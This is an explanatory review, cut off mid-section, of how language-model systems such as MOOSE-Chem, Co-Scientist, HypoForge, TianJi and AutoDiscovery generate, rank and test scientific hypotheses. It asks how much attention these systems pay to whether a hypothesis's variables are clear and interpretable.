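# Scientific hypotheses generated by language models, and how much attention their interpretability gets

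## What makes a hypothesis testable and interpretable

Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to write by training on huge collections of text. Scientists now use them to propose hypotheses. A researcher supplies a goal, some papers or a table of data, and the model writes a claim that might be true and worth testing. Some systems use several agents, which are language models with a role, tools and the ability to take several steps towards a goal. In Google's Co-Scientist, one of the systems that King (2026) surveys in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, agents generate, debate, rank and refine biomedical hypotheses.

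One criticism of this research is that it has pursued novelty and efficiency but neglected whether people can understand the hypotheses and their variables. Whether that is fair depends partly on what "hypothesis" and "interpretability" mean, and researchers use both terms for several different things.

### The parts of a hypothesis

A hypothesis is a claim, which could turn out to be false, that certain variables are related in a particular way under stated conditions. The conditions are its context, such as "men over the age of 30". A variable is a property that can differ between cases, such as a drug dose or the tone of a headline. The relation is how the variables go together, such as one rising as the other falls. *DiscoveryBench* (2024), a set of data-analysis tasks for language models, scores answers on these three parts.

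Many papers use "hypothesis" more loosely. Wu and Rajtmajer (2025), in *From Philosophy to NLU*, found language processing researchers applying the word to rough ideas, claims extracted from finished papers, whole proposals with test procedures, and formal expressions. Technical papers often don't define the term, so its meaning depends on the benchmark dataset. A multi-section proposal for microfluidic chips modeled on keratin scales and a single sentence about which tweets get retweeted therefore both count as generated hypotheses, which makes the systems that produced them hard to compare.

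A hypothesis is testable if some feasible observation would count against it. This idea goes back to the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that confirmations are easy to find if you look for them, so they should count only when the claim ran a real risk of failing. *A Survey on Hypothesis Generation for Scientific Discovery* (Alkan, Sourav and colleagues, 2025) takes its definition from him. The prompts in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) also require a specific, falsifiable prediction about how variables relate. King adds that the observation should come out differently under rival explanations and should be possible to make safely, ethically and at a proportionate cost.

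To test a hypothesis, a researcher also needs an operationalization, a rule for measuring or manipulating each variable. Neuroscientists often use blood oxygenation as a measure of neural activity, and psychologists often use reaction times as a measure of cognition. Thompson and Skau (2023), in *On the scope of scientific hypotheses*, point out that such measures rest on assumptions the experiment does not test. If the result does not support the hypothesis, the researcher can blame one of these assumptions instead of rejecting the hypothesis.

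They prevent that by writing the measurement choices into the hypothesis, which takes the form "the variables **XY** have a relationship **R** with pipeline **P**". The pipeline is the chain of decisions that turns raw data into variables. Each letter stands for a set of possibilities that would make the hypothesis true, and smaller sets make a narrower hypothesis. For example, "there is some relationship between *x* and *y*" allows any slope, while "there is a positive linear relationship with a slope of 0.5" allows only one. If the narrow claim is true, so is the broad one. Pipelines work the same way. Compared with a claim about analysis *p*₁ alone, a claim that holds under *p*₁ *or* *p*₂ is broader, and one that must hold under both is narrower.

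Novelty is how much a hypothesis differs from what others have published. According to Alkan and colleagues, automated measures often estimate this as the distance in meaning between a new hypothesis and existing papers. Thompson and Skau instead count a hypothesis as novel if it is narrower than established knowledge, though they also allow for other kinds of novelty, such as new theories. Suppose one study predicts a positive relationship and finds a slope of 0.6, and a second study then predicts a slope of exactly 0.6 and finds it. The second prediction is novel on their account, though a measure of textual distance would probably rate its novelty close to zero. If narrowing counts as novelty, defining a variable more exactly can make a hypothesis both clearer and more novel. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) compared widely used automated measures of novelty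 with expert judgments and found only weak agreement.

Efficiency is how much time, money, computation or experimental effort a system spends for each useful hypothesis or result. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026), for example, presents a system that recovers hidden mechanisms with fewer queries than earlier methods. Efficiency also limits how narrow a first hypothesis should be. Thompson and Skau argue that a researcher who does not yet know whether virtual reality distorts people's sense of how much they have exercised would waste effort by predicting a 0.5% loss of accuracy per hour of use. If that prediction failed, many equally exact ones would remain to be tested.

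### Four things called interpretability

The interpretability of a hypothesis is how well a person can say what its variables mean, how to measure them, how they relate and why the relation should hold. In practice, the word covers four separate properties: a person can read the hypothesis, each variable has a clear meaning and a way to measure it, the hypothesis gives a mechanism (the process that produces the relation), and someone can trace how the system arrived at it.

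An invented example helps to keep these apart. A news site wants to know which headlines get clicks. A program turns each headline into a list of several hundred numbers (a text representation), and a regression shows that one of the numbers goes with clicks. Here are four hypotheses that might come out of the project:

- Dimension 217 of the text representation predicts clicks.
- Emotionally engaging headlines resonate with readers.
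- When the site shows two headlines for the same article to randomly chosen readers, the headline that mentions someone being surprised or shocked gets more clicks per showing, by at least 0.2 percentage points.
- The same, because readers click to find out what caused the surprise.

The surprise hypothesis comes with a measurement rule. Two people who have not seen the click counts mark whether each headline "mentions someone being surprised or shocked", and a third settles disagreements. The hypothesis would be refuted if the site collected 2,000 new pairs, each with one surprise headline and one without, and the 95% confidence interval for the average difference lay entirely below 0.2 points.

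Suppose also that the team saved the regression behind dimension 217 but not the chatbot session that produced the vague sentence. An analyst wrote the surprise hypothesis after reading the headlines that scored highest on dimension 217, and logged the work. Someone added the reason later without saying where it came from.

| Version | Testable | Readable | Clear variables | Mechanism | Traceable route |
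|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dimension 217 | Yes | Barely | Measurement but no meaning | No | Yes |
| Emotionally engaging | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Surprise, with measurement rule | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Surprise, with a reason | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | In part |

The first row shows that a hypothesis can be testable without being interpretable. Anyone with the program can compute dimension 217 for next month's headlines and check whether it is still associated with clicks, but nobody can say what the number represents or write a headline that has more of it. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, distinguish features, the numerical values that represent an input, from concepts, which are characteristics that a person can describe and that an input may or may not have. Turning a feature into a concept takes separate work. The statistical procedure in *Interpretable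 Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) returns its discoveries as a set of coordinates, and only a later step puts them into words. Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, take that step for real headlines. They use a sparse autoencoder, a neural network that rewrites a text representation as a few active features, many of which have a description in words.

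A hypothesis can also have clear variables but no mechanism. Sato (2025), in *Interestingness First Classifiers*, built a method that looks for surprising rules in data. One rule it found was that papers with a colon in the title get slightly more citations. The rule picked the more cited of two similar papers about 52% of the time, over some 17,000 test cases, so the effect is small but probably real. The variable is unambiguous, but the reason for the effect is a guess; Sato suggests that two-part titles may be catchier. King separates hypotheses that predict an outcome from those that predict the effect of an intervention and those that identify the process at work. Without its reason, the surprise hypothesis only predicts an outcome. Showing the headlines to readers at random rules out differences between readers, but surprise headlines may also be shorter or blunter than the ones they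 were compared with, so an editor who adds "shocked" to a dull headline may gain nothing.

A mechanism is worth including in a hypothesis when it has testable consequences beyond the data that suggested it. For example, if readers click on surprising headlines to learn the cause of the surprise, the advantage of those headlines should shrink when they already give the cause. The hypothesis without the mechanism does not imply this prediction.

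The reason a language model gives for a hypothesis may not describe how it reached that hypothesis. *Rethinking Interpretability in the Era of Large Language Models* (2024) reviewed evidence that models often gave convincing explanations that contradicted their own answers to related questions. Those models are now old, but even a better model's stated reason is different from a record of what the system searched, which data it used and which candidates it dropped. A reader can check that record even where the stated reason is wrong.

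All four properties differ from the interpretability of the model, which is how well a person can explain the AI system's internal workings. A logistic regression is a transparent model, but if its input columns are named "feature A" and "feature B", its rules will mean nothing to a reader without the key. (Sato's method cannot handle such tables at all.) Conversely, the surprise hypothesis would be just as clear if a model that nobody understands had written it. Surveys of the field tend to blur this distinction. Alkan and colleagues, discussing interpretability, object that most language models are black boxes, which makes it hard to trace the rationale behind a hypothesis. Kulkarni, Alotaibi and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific Hypothesis Generation and Validation*, raise the same objection to whole systems and recommend logic-based reasoning and explainable AI. Both complaints concern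 the model and how it reaches a hypothesis, so researchers could resolve them completely and still produce unclear hypotheses, such as those about emotionally engaging headlines.

### From explicit rules to fluent sentences

Earlier discovery programs produced hypotheses that were easier to trace to their sources. In 1986 Don Swanson noticed that one body of medical research tied Raynaud's syndrome, a disorder of blood flow to the fingers and toes, to viscous blood and clumping platelets, while another reported that fish oil reduced both. No paper connected the two, so Swanson proposed that fish oil might help Raynaud's patients. The search for such unconnected findings became known as literature-based discovery, and later programs such as ARROWSMITH looked for the linking terms automatically. Anyone can check how such a hypothesis was reached, because it rests on two published findings and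 the term they share. However, King notes that a large network of concepts contains enormous numbers of such connections, and that most of them are scientifically meaningless.

Symbolic systems worked from explicit variables and rules. BACON, a program of the 1970s and 1980s, searched tables of measurements for constant ratios and products and so rediscovered the form of well-known scientific laws. The robot scientist Adam, which King helped to build and considers the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge through its own experiments, studied the genes of yeast. It held its background knowledge and its competing hypotheses in logic, chose experiments that would tell the hypotheses apart, carried them out with laboratory robots and revised the probability of each hypothesis in light of the results. Work of this kind often relies on abduction, which logicians write as

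Theory ∧ Hypothesis ⊨ Observation

The task is to find a hypothesis that, together with what biologists already accept, entails what they observed. The hypothesis might be that a gene of unknown function has a particular job. Someone who doubts the hypothesis can inspect each term and each step of the derivation.

That clarity came partly from the people who had supplied the vocabulary. King writes that when logic-based programs invented their own intermediate concepts, the results often lacked a clear meaning, the same problem as with dimension 217. The programs also needed their input in the right form. According to *From Reasoning to Learning* (2025), formal hypotheses allow inference with guarantees of correctness, but traditional symbolic solvers struggled to extract what they needed from observations in ordinary language.

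Statistical methods such as topic models and word counts can find patterns in ordinary text, but according to *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026), people cannot read those patterns directly as hypotheses. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) reports that machine learning in economics could direct a researcher's attention, but a person still had to formulate and name the hypothesis.

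Language models now do the formulating and naming, so readable wording is the one property of the four that takes almost no effort. It is also the least informative to a scientist. King worries mainly that what these models write can be fluent and plausible but only weakly connected to truth, and that a model may invent a mechanism with no physical meaning.

### The claim of neglect

Researchers do mention interpretability, and Kulkarni and colleagues list it among the pressing concerns, so the claim that it is neglected is false if it means that nobody raises it. In its strong form, the claim is that researchers tune and score their systems for novelty and efficiency, while hardly anyone checks whether a reader could say what the variables in a hypothesis mean and how to measure them. A system could then improve on every published score while its hypotheses become harder to use.

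*Mechanist* (2026) presents a system for finding out how AI models work inside, in which a second language model scores each hypothesis on novelty, impact and testability. *AI4Research* (2025), a broad survey, says the goal of AI for discovery is to speed up research. It divides the field into five categories; one is the assessment of novelty and significance, and none has interpretability in its name. In the early evaluations described in *LLM4SR* (2025), experts were asked about novelty and validity. *DN-Hypo-Pipeline* (2026) argues that when generators fill in templates, the template limits what a hypothesis can be, which reduces falsifiability and explanatory depth.

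This is only suggestive, because survey headings are a crude gauge of attention and *DN-Hypo-Pipeline* argues for its own alternative. A testability score also covers part of what the critics want, since a judge who cannot tell how to measure a variable should give the hypothesis a lower score, although dimension 217 would still pass.

Other work suggests the opposite. The social-science prompt in *Before the Action* (2026), a benchmark for hypothesis discovery, requires a single falsifiable or assessable claim that names concrete entities, processes or relationships, along with a numbered plan for validating it. Lecture slides from the US National Bureau of Economic Research describe hypothesis generation as discovering what to measure and how it relates to the quantities economists care about, which puts the variable first. Movva and colleagues aimed to produce interpretable hypotheses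 and report using one to two orders of magnitude less computation than recent methods based on language models, so at least in that case efficiency and interpretability went together. Prompts and stated aims are also weak evidence, because a model instructed to be specific may still produce vague hypotheses.

Better evidence would come from counting what evaluations actually score and from experiments with readers. The count should not rely on the word "interpretability", because a benchmark that checks whether a system found the right variable measures part of it without using the word, and a paper that advertises an interpretable model may measure none of it. In the experiments, scientists would read hypotheses from systems tuned for novelty, then try to define the variables, propose a measurement and describe a result that would prove the hypothesis wrong. If they manage it easily, the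 neglect may be real but has done little harm. If they fail on the hypotheses that score highest, the strong claim is right. Either result would also help answer what makes a generated hypothesis "good", which *Large Language Models* (2024), a framework for using these models in economics, leaves open.

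## How language models propose hypotheses from the literature

The simplest way to get a hypothesis from a language model is to ask for one. A researcher describes a problem, perhaps with a summary of earlier work, and asks for a claim worth testing. This is called zero-shot prompting. In few-shot prompting, the request also includes examples of good hypotheses. Neither method involves any search or checking, and the model may not define the variables or propose a mechanism unless the researcher asks it to.

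*TianJi* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that asking a single language model for hypotheses can produce ones that look reasonable but have no basis in fact. Better models have made this method harder to beat, though. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) reports that some single reasoning models from early 2025 were competitive with Google's team of agents, by that system's own ratings, and used much less computation.

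A harder problem is telling whether a model has generated a hypothesis or repeated one from its training data. If you ask a current model how to treat Raynaud's syndrome, it will probably mention fish oil, because its training data include Swanson's proposal and decades of discussion of it. The more interesting question is whether a model trained only on what Swanson had read would make the same connection.

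Some systems use retrieval, which means they search for relevant papers and add them to the prompt. This gives the model facts to work from and shows whether someone has already published the idea. SciMON, a 2024 system for language processing and biochemistry, retrieved papers that were close in meaning to the research problem or connected to it by citations, then revised its hypotheses to make them more novel. Feedback on novelty doesn't encourage a system to define its variables, and may even reward vagueness, since a vague claim is hard to match to any earlier paper.

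Retrieval by similarity also tends to find the wrong papers. The nearest neighbors of a paper on Raynaud's syndrome are other papers on Raynaud's syndrome, but the fish oil research that Swanson needed never mentioned the disease. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) make this objection more generally in *MOOSE-Chem*. Combining a problem with a paper already known to be linked to it will probably not give anything new, and a paper on the same topic as the problem adds little.

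### Inspirations from unrelated papers

MOOSE-Chem looks instead for "inspirations", papers that could help solve the problem but that nobody has connected to it. It extends MOOSE, an earlier system for social science, which used one inspiration per hypothesis. One was usually enough because social-science hypotheses typically relate one independent variable to one dependent variable. Chemists often combine several components, so MOOSE-Chem allows up to three inspirations.

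The underlying assumption is that most chemistry hypotheses *h* come from a research background *b* and a few inspirations *i*₁ to *i*ₖ. Yang and colleagues use it to break the task into steps:

P(*h* | *b*) ≈ ∏ⱼ₌₁ᵏ P(*i*ⱼ | *b*, *h*ⱼ₋₁, *I*) · P(*h*ⱼ | *b*, *i*ⱼ, *h*ⱼ₋₁), where *h*₀ = ∅

The left side is the probability of reaching the hypothesis from the background alone. On the right, each round *j* has two factors. The first is the probability of picking a useful inspiration from the whole literature *I*, given the background and the hypothesis so far. The second is the probability of combining that inspiration with the background to form the next version of the hypothesis. In Swanson's case, *b* is what doctors knew about Raynaud's syndrome, *i*₁ is the research on fish oil, and *h*₁ is the claim that fish oil might help. A second round might add a paper on how quickly fish oil affects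 the blood, turning *h*₁ into a claim about a treatment of a certain length.

Splitting the task this way makes the search manageable. A collection of 3,000 papers contains about 4.5 billion possible sets of three, but a system that adds one inspiration at a time doesn't have to consider them all. MOOSE-Chem shows the model 15 titles and abstracts at once and asks it to pick the three that would help most and explain why. One pass reduces 3,000 papers to 600, and a second reduces those to 120.

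Yang and colleagues tested this on 51 chemistry papers from 2024, mostly from *Nature*, its sister journals and *Science*. Chemistry PhD students had divided each paper into background, inspirations and hypothesis. The model, GPT-4o, was trained on data only up to October 2023, so it could not have memorized the answers. After two passes, the remaining 4% of the collection contained 87% of the right inspirations. However, the other papers in the collection were randomly selected from highly cited chemistry papers in *Nature*, which made the useful ones easier to spot than they would be among dozens that almost fit. ResearchBench, a later benchmark, also divides discovery into steps centered on inspirations.

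Forming a hypothesis also requires working out how the inspiration fits with the background knowledge. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks. Someone who knew multi-layer logistic regression and had just looked up the chain rule from calculus might still need many attempts to see how the two fit together. MOOSE-Chem therefore combines the same background and inspiration in several ways, called mutations. The model criticizes each mutation for validity, novelty, clarity and significance, revises it, and then merges the best parts of them all.

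Another prompt then scores the merged hypotheses for validity, novelty, significance and potential, and the 15 with the highest averages go on to the next round. Clarity is not scored, so it affects how the system rewrites hypotheses but not which ones advance. Neither the feedback nor the scoring criteria include a mechanism. A chemist who wanted each variable defined would have to rely on the feedback on clarity.

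The results depend heavily on who judged them. GPT-4o scored the generated hypotheses against the originals on a scale from 0 to 5, and the best one for each question averaged 4.0. Two experts then rescored the four hypotheses that GPT-4o had rated highest for each question, and the best of the four averaged only about 2.1, which is still a real achievement for a 2024 model but a much smaller one. The experts found at least two of the original's key points in 21 of the 51 cases and none in six.

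Reading only the top of the system's own ranking would also have given a scientist almost no help in finding the matches. Hypotheses that GPT-4o rated as full matches were on average 49% of the way down the list, and those that had used none of the right inspirations were 50% of the way down. Yang and colleagues note that some of the unmatched hypotheses may have been good too, which would obscure the difference.

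### From a general idea to a recipe

Hypotheses assembled from inspirations tend to be general. *MOOSE-Chem2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) includes the example of a suggestion to make hierarchical 3D copper, which is too general for a chemist to do much with. The detailed version is to oxidize copper foil by soaking it for 15 minutes, without heating, in a mixture of 0.5 M ammonium persulfate and 2 M sodium hydroxide, and it includes a prediction of the nanostructure that will form.

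MOOSE-Chem2 starts with a general hypothesis and looks for the set of details to add, or superfluous parts to delete, that would make it as good as possible. If there are *n* possible edits and *m* of them belong in the final version, the number of combinations is

*n*! / (*m*! (*n* − *m*)!)

Choosing 10 edits from 50 possible ones (both numbers are invented) gives about 10 billion combinations. In practice, nobody knows *n* or *m*, and the only list of possible edits is what the model can think up.

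The system therefore works through five levels, which chemists helped to design:

1. the reaction mechanism
2. the general kind of component needed
3. the specific components
4. the full details of those components
5. the experimental conditions

Suppose the 50 invented edits are split evenly across five levels, and the system has to choose two of the ten at each level. Each level then has 45 possible pairs, which makes 225 in all if the system can settle each level before moving on to the next.

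Yang and colleagues give a second reason for starting with the general idea. At each step the model proposes an edit, revises the result once for validity, novelty and specificity, and compares it with the previous version. It keeps the new version only if it judges it better, and stops after three failures in a row. A search like this easily gets stuck. With detailed recipes, a small change in concentration can ruin a good idea, so the search may settle on a mediocre recipe that any single change would make worse. Yang and colleagues suggest that when a model judges a general idea, it roughly averages over the recipes the idea could lead to. These averages vary more smoothly than the recipes, so there are fewer places to get stuck.

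One weakness of this hypothesis about how language models judge ideas is that an average can hide one excellent recipe among many poor ones. A top-down search would then reject the idea before reaching that recipe. The method also assumes that the best choices at the general levels remain the best once the details are added, although the same paper warns that the edits depend on one another and that early errors can spread.

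Still, the search with levels worked better than the alternatives. On the same 51 papers, this time with GPT-4o-mini, the step-by-step search without levels recovered at least part of 17% of the components in the original hypotheses. Repeating that search and merging the results raised the figure to 32%, and adding the levels raised it to 40%. The levels also made the hypotheses more detailed, and two chemistry PhD students preferred the version with levels to each of the others in about three quarters of cases. When the model compared the hypotheses for novelty, the results were about even.

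MOOSE-Chem2 looks for the hypothesis that the model itself would rate highest out of all those it could write. Unlike MOOSE-Chem, it searches in levels, starting with a mechanism and ending with experimental conditions, so a finished hypothesis should contain both. The copper recipe fully specifies what the chemist has to do, but the outcome can remain vague, because a recipe for making a material does not include a rule for measuring how well the material works.

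### The agents of Co-Scientist

MOOSE-Chem and MOOSE-Chem2 follow a fixed sequence of steps, while Co-Scientist runs many tasks in parallel and continues for as long as it has computation available. In the version Gottweis and colleagues describe, every agent was a Gemini 2.0 model with its own prompts and access to tools such as web search. A Supervisor agent divides the work among them and assigns computation based on progress statistics, including whether new ideas or improved old ones have been doing better.

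A scientist first writes a research goal, which can be one sentence or a long document with hundreds of papers attached. The system turns this goal into a plan with criteria for judging hypotheses. The default criteria are plausibility, novelty, testability, safety and fit to the scientist's goal. A plausible hypothesis has no obvious flaws, and it states and justifies any conflict with established knowledge. A testable hypothesis is one the scientist could check by experiment within the limits they have set. The safety criterion is meant to block dangerous or unethical research.

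Interpretability is not one of the system's defaults, but scientists can configure it by asking for output in a format that is easier to read. They could also add a criterion that every hypothesis must define its variables.

The **Generation** agent writes the first hypotheses, using four main strategies. It can search the web and build on a summary of what it finds, or simulate a debate among experts to reach a refined hypothesis. It can look for intermediate assumptions that would lead to a discovery if they were true, and combine them into a hypothesis. It can also review what the system has produced so far and move into areas it has missed. The strategy based on intermediate assumptions is the most useful for a reader, because it shows what would have to be true for the hypothesis to hold.

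The **Reflection** agent acts as a peer reviewer. It first discards weak hypotheses in a quick review without web search, then checks the rest against the literature in a full review. In a "deep verification" review, it breaks a hypothesis into assumptions and sub-assumptions, checks each one separately, and decides whether any error is fatal or fixable. In other reviews, it checks whether the hypothesis explains puzzling results in earlier papers, or goes through the proposed mechanism or experiment step by step to find where it might fail. A stated mechanism gives the agent more to check, but the default criteria don't require one.

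Web search greatly improved the agent's judgments of novelty. When Gottweis and colleagues gave it ideas that were already in print, it rated their novelty at 6.1 out of 10 without search and 2.4 with it. Search improved judgments of correctness much less. On GPQA, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, it raised the score for how well the reviews separated right answers from wrong ones from 0.643 to 0.651, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. That was with Gemini 2.0 Flash, and newer models should do better, but it suggests that this version was much better at recognizing old ideas than false ones.

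The Ranking agent runs a tournament in which hypotheses compete in pairs. For the top-ranked ones, the model simulates a scientific debate over several turns, focusing on novelty, correctness and testability, and then picks a winner. Lower-ranked pairs get a single comparison to save computation. The debates also reduce language models' tendency to favor whichever option comes first.

The **Evolution** agent tries to improve the top-ranked hypotheses. It fills gaps in their reasoning with evidence from papers, makes them more practical, combines the best parts of several hypotheses, simplifies them, or deliberately moves away from them to find something different. Every result is a new hypothesis that must compete in the tournament, so a bad revision cannot replace a good original. Simplification is the change most likely to make a hypothesis clearer, though its stated purpose is easier testing.

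The Proximity agent measures how similar the hypotheses are, taking the research goal into account. The system uses this to remove duplicates, show the scientist a varied selection, and arrange matches between similar hypotheses.

The **Meta-review** agent looks for patterns across all the reviews and debates, and the system adds its summary to the other agents' prompts for the next round. Gottweis and colleagues give the example of searching for drugs against ALS, a fatal disease of the nerve cells that control movement. If 90% of reviews included the concern that a drug might not get from the blood into the brain, the summary would ensure that all later reviews included a check for it. This lets the system improve during a run without changing the underlying model. At the end, the same agent writes an overview of the best hypotheses and suggests experiments, if necessary in the format of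 a grant application.

The scientist can add reviews, new constraints or rival hypotheses at any point, and these enter the same tournament. In a search for leukemia treatments, an expert spent less than an hour setting the goal and about three hours reviewing the results. Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026), which announced access to the system for individual researchers, reports that most of the computation goes to verifying hypotheses rather than generating them.

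### One match in the tournament

The tournament uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. The difference between two ratings gives each side's expected score, which is roughly its chance of winning:

*E*₁ = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*₂ − *R*₁)/400))

After the match, the rating changes in proportion to how surprising the result was:

new *R*₁ = *R*₁ + *K*(*S*₁ − *E*₁)

Here *S*₁ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and *K* sets how far one match can move a rating.

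Suppose that a new hypothesis about an ALS drug meets one of the leaders. Co-Scientist starts every hypothesis at 1200. The leader's rating of 1400 and a *K* of 32 are illustrative. The newcomer's expected score is

1 / (1 + 10^(200/400)) = 1 / (1 + 3.16) ≈ 0.24

The newcomer wins the debate because the leader's drug may not reach the brain. The newcomer's rating rises by 32 × (1 − 0.24) ≈ 24 points to 1224, and the leader's falls to 1376. If the leader had won, as expected, it would have gained only about 8 points, and the newcomer would have lost the same number.

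*S*₁ records the verdict of an LLM judge but not the reason for it, so a high rating means that the judge preferred this hypothesis to the others in the same tournament. Gottweis and colleagues point out that Elo is not the system's direct target. But the Evolution agent builds on the top-ranked hypotheses, so it develops more new hypotheses from those that win matches, much as it would if Elo were the target.

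A single rating also obscures trade-offs. One hypothesis might beat another on novelty but lose to a third on testability, so the three may have no consistent order. The rating doesn't show which criterion decided a match either. A hypothesis whose variables nobody can measure should lose on testability, but it may still win the match if it is exciting enough.

In practice, the task often supplies the variables. For one search, Gottweis and colleagues limited Co-Scientist to 2,300 approved drugs and 34 types of cancer. A hypothesis about a specific drug and cancer already has a clear cause, and cancer researchers have standard ways to measure whether a drug kills cells. Each proposal also included a possible mechanism of action. This helps explain how a system with no criterion for defined variables could produce hypotheses that went straight into laboratory tests. The system would get much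 less help from a question about what makes a headline engaging, where the main difficulty is finding and defining the variable.

### Learned skills and staged seminars

*HypoForge* (Qian, Lei and colleagues, 2026) starts with datasets rather than papers, but its main idea would also work for literature. It writes down general lessons, which it calls skills, and uses them on new problems, whereas Co-Scientist adds its lessons to the prompts of the run that produced them. The skills are instructions on matters such as choosing informative variables, reasoning about causes and avoiding common mistakes. After each round, a language model rewrites them based on how the last batch of hypotheses scored, and the system keeps the new version only if it leads to better scores.

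HypoForge asks for more than the other systems do. Each hypothesis must state a testable relationship between variables and its expected direction. The score is

*F* × *T* × *V* × (*G* × *C* × *S* × *N*)^(1/4)

*F* (falsifiability), *T* (consistency with theory) and *V* (whether data could verify the claim) are pass-or-fail marks, and one failure reduces the whole score to zero. *G* (grounding in evidence), *C* (causal plausibility), *S* (structural clarity) and *N* (novelty) are marks between 0 and 1.

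Clarity therefore counts as much as novelty, which is unusual, but high marks elsewhere can make up for low clarity. For example, a hypothesis that passed all three tests, got 0.4 for clarity and had perfect marks for everything else would score 0.4^(1/4) ≈ 0.80, slightly above HypoForge's average of 0.785. To guarantee clear variables, the developers could make clarity a fourth pass-or-fail test.

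On problems it had not trained on, HypoForge covered 65% of the reference hypotheses with its learned skills and 41% without them, though the results varied a lot between runs. The quality score also rose from 0.724 to 0.785 with the skills, but this is weaker evidence because the same scorer had guided the learning. Plain zero-shot prompting covered 52%, more than either of two purpose-built systems. One of these, the sparse autoencoder method of Movva and colleagues, covered 21%, and may have done poorly because the datasets had at most 1,750 examples.

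TianJi, which works on atmospheric science, uses a seminar instead of a tournament. Several researcher agents, each of which can have its own specialty, read abstracts and propose hypotheses. In later rounds they criticize one another's proposals, and an agent whose proposal was criticized speaks first in the next round and decides which objections to accept. A host agent scores every hypothesis for "scientificity", rationality, novelty and effectiveness, and at the end a chief scientist agent chooses the winner. None of the four scores measures whether a hypothesis gives a mechanism or defines its variables. Zhang and colleagues themselves asked for a specific physical mechanism to explain why typhoons suddenly change course when they set the topic for their test, and they listed the factors to consider.

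The scores rose over six rounds, from 33 to 38 for one agent. This is weak evidence that the debate reached a high-quality consensus, because the agents were revising their hypotheses in response to those scores and nobody tested the winning hypothesis. Zhang and colleagues consider it strong proof.

The two hypotheses that TianJi did test, in a weather simulator, came from elsewhere, and they show why defined variables matter. One was that a sea surface 2°C warmer would push Typhoon In-fa clearly to the north. Anyone can read a typhoon's position off a map, so this could be checked. The hypothesis failed because the simulated storm did not shift north, and after landfall it ran slightly to the south.

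The other hypothesis was that dry soil strengthens the "cold pool gust front" (the cold outflow at the front of a squall line, or row of thunderstorms) and makes the storms move faster and last longer. In the simulation with dry soil, the temperature difference between the cold pool and its surroundings was 20% smaller, and the squall line broke into fragments. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless report strong support for the hypothesis, arguing that the drier air let the outflow advance more easily. The hypothesis did not define how to measure the strength of a gust front. If it had used the temperature difference, the same simulation would have counted against it.

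## Choosing what to test, designing the experiment and writing it up

Language models can now write hypotheses faster than many laboratories can test them. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the US and the UK for *AI in Science*. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research, such as physical experiments or data collection. These are the scientists' own impressions. Hall points out in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the respondents came from online panels, so frequent users of AI may be overrepresented.

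A backlog matters more in some fields than in others. In mathematics, a computer can often check a candidate solution at almost no cost, so it makes sense to generate thousands. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts this with biomedical research, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. A biologist who picks the wrong hypothesis can lose months testing it.

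Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the survey did not look at the quality of the hypotheses waiting to be tested, though he suspects many are worth considering. He thinks AI could help to rank them by feasibility, novelty and expected value. His criteria do not include whether a hypothesis has clear variables, though feasibility partly covers this. About half of the survey's respondents said that AI encouraged safer projects in their own work.

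Scientists already ask chatbots for this kind of advice. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analyzed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic users of ChatGPT. When these scientists were developing a specific research question, they typically supplied the idea and asked the model to refine or evaluate it. The model's answer is an opinion, much like a judge's verdict in Co-Scientist's tournament. Other systems calculate how much information a test would provide, or has provided, and choose on that basis.

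### Rewarding surprise

AutoDiscovery, which Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues presented in a 2025 paper of the same name, explores a dataset without a research question from the user. It rewards Bayesian surprise, which is how far a belief moves when evidence arrives. The belief in this case is the language model's:

1. The model proposes a hypothesis about the dataset.
2. The system asks the model repeatedly whether the hypothesis is true, and estimates its belief from the answers.
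3. Agents write and run an analysis that tests the hypothesis.
4. The system asks again, this time with the results in the prompt.
5. It scores the change in belief and spends more of its search on hypotheses that build on the surprising ones.

The score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If *p* is the probability that the hypothesis is true before the test and *q* is the probability afterwards, a simple version is

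surprise = *q* log₂(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log₂((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

Suppose the model gives a hypothesis a 20% chance of being true, and the data raise this to 90%. The surprise is about 1.65 bits. If the model had started at 80% and ended at the same 90%, it would have been only about 0.05 bits. (AutoDiscovery compares whole distributions over the belief, not single probabilities, but the effect is the same.)

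On 21 real datasets, AutoDiscovery found 5% to 29% more results that were surprising to the model than competing search methods did with the same budget. This is roughly as expected, since the system searches for such results. Experts in the relevant fields also found about two thirds of its discoveries surprising, which is more informative.

The system can calculate the surprise only after it has run the test, so a chemist can't use the rule to choose between two expensive experiments. The rule does help in choosing where to look next in a dataset, because each test there takes only a little computing time.

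A flawed analysis can also produce a surprising result. Suppose AutoDiscovery tests whether emotionally engaging headlines get more clicks, and its code measures engagement by counting exclamation marks. If headlines with more exclamation marks get fewer clicks, the model's belief in the hypothesis may reverse, and the hypothesis will earn a high reward even though the analysis measured the wrong thing. A vague variable gives the system more ways to make this mistake.

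### Looking for disagreement

LLM-AutoSciLab chooses its experiments before it has the data. It looks for the experiment on which rival hypotheses disagree most.

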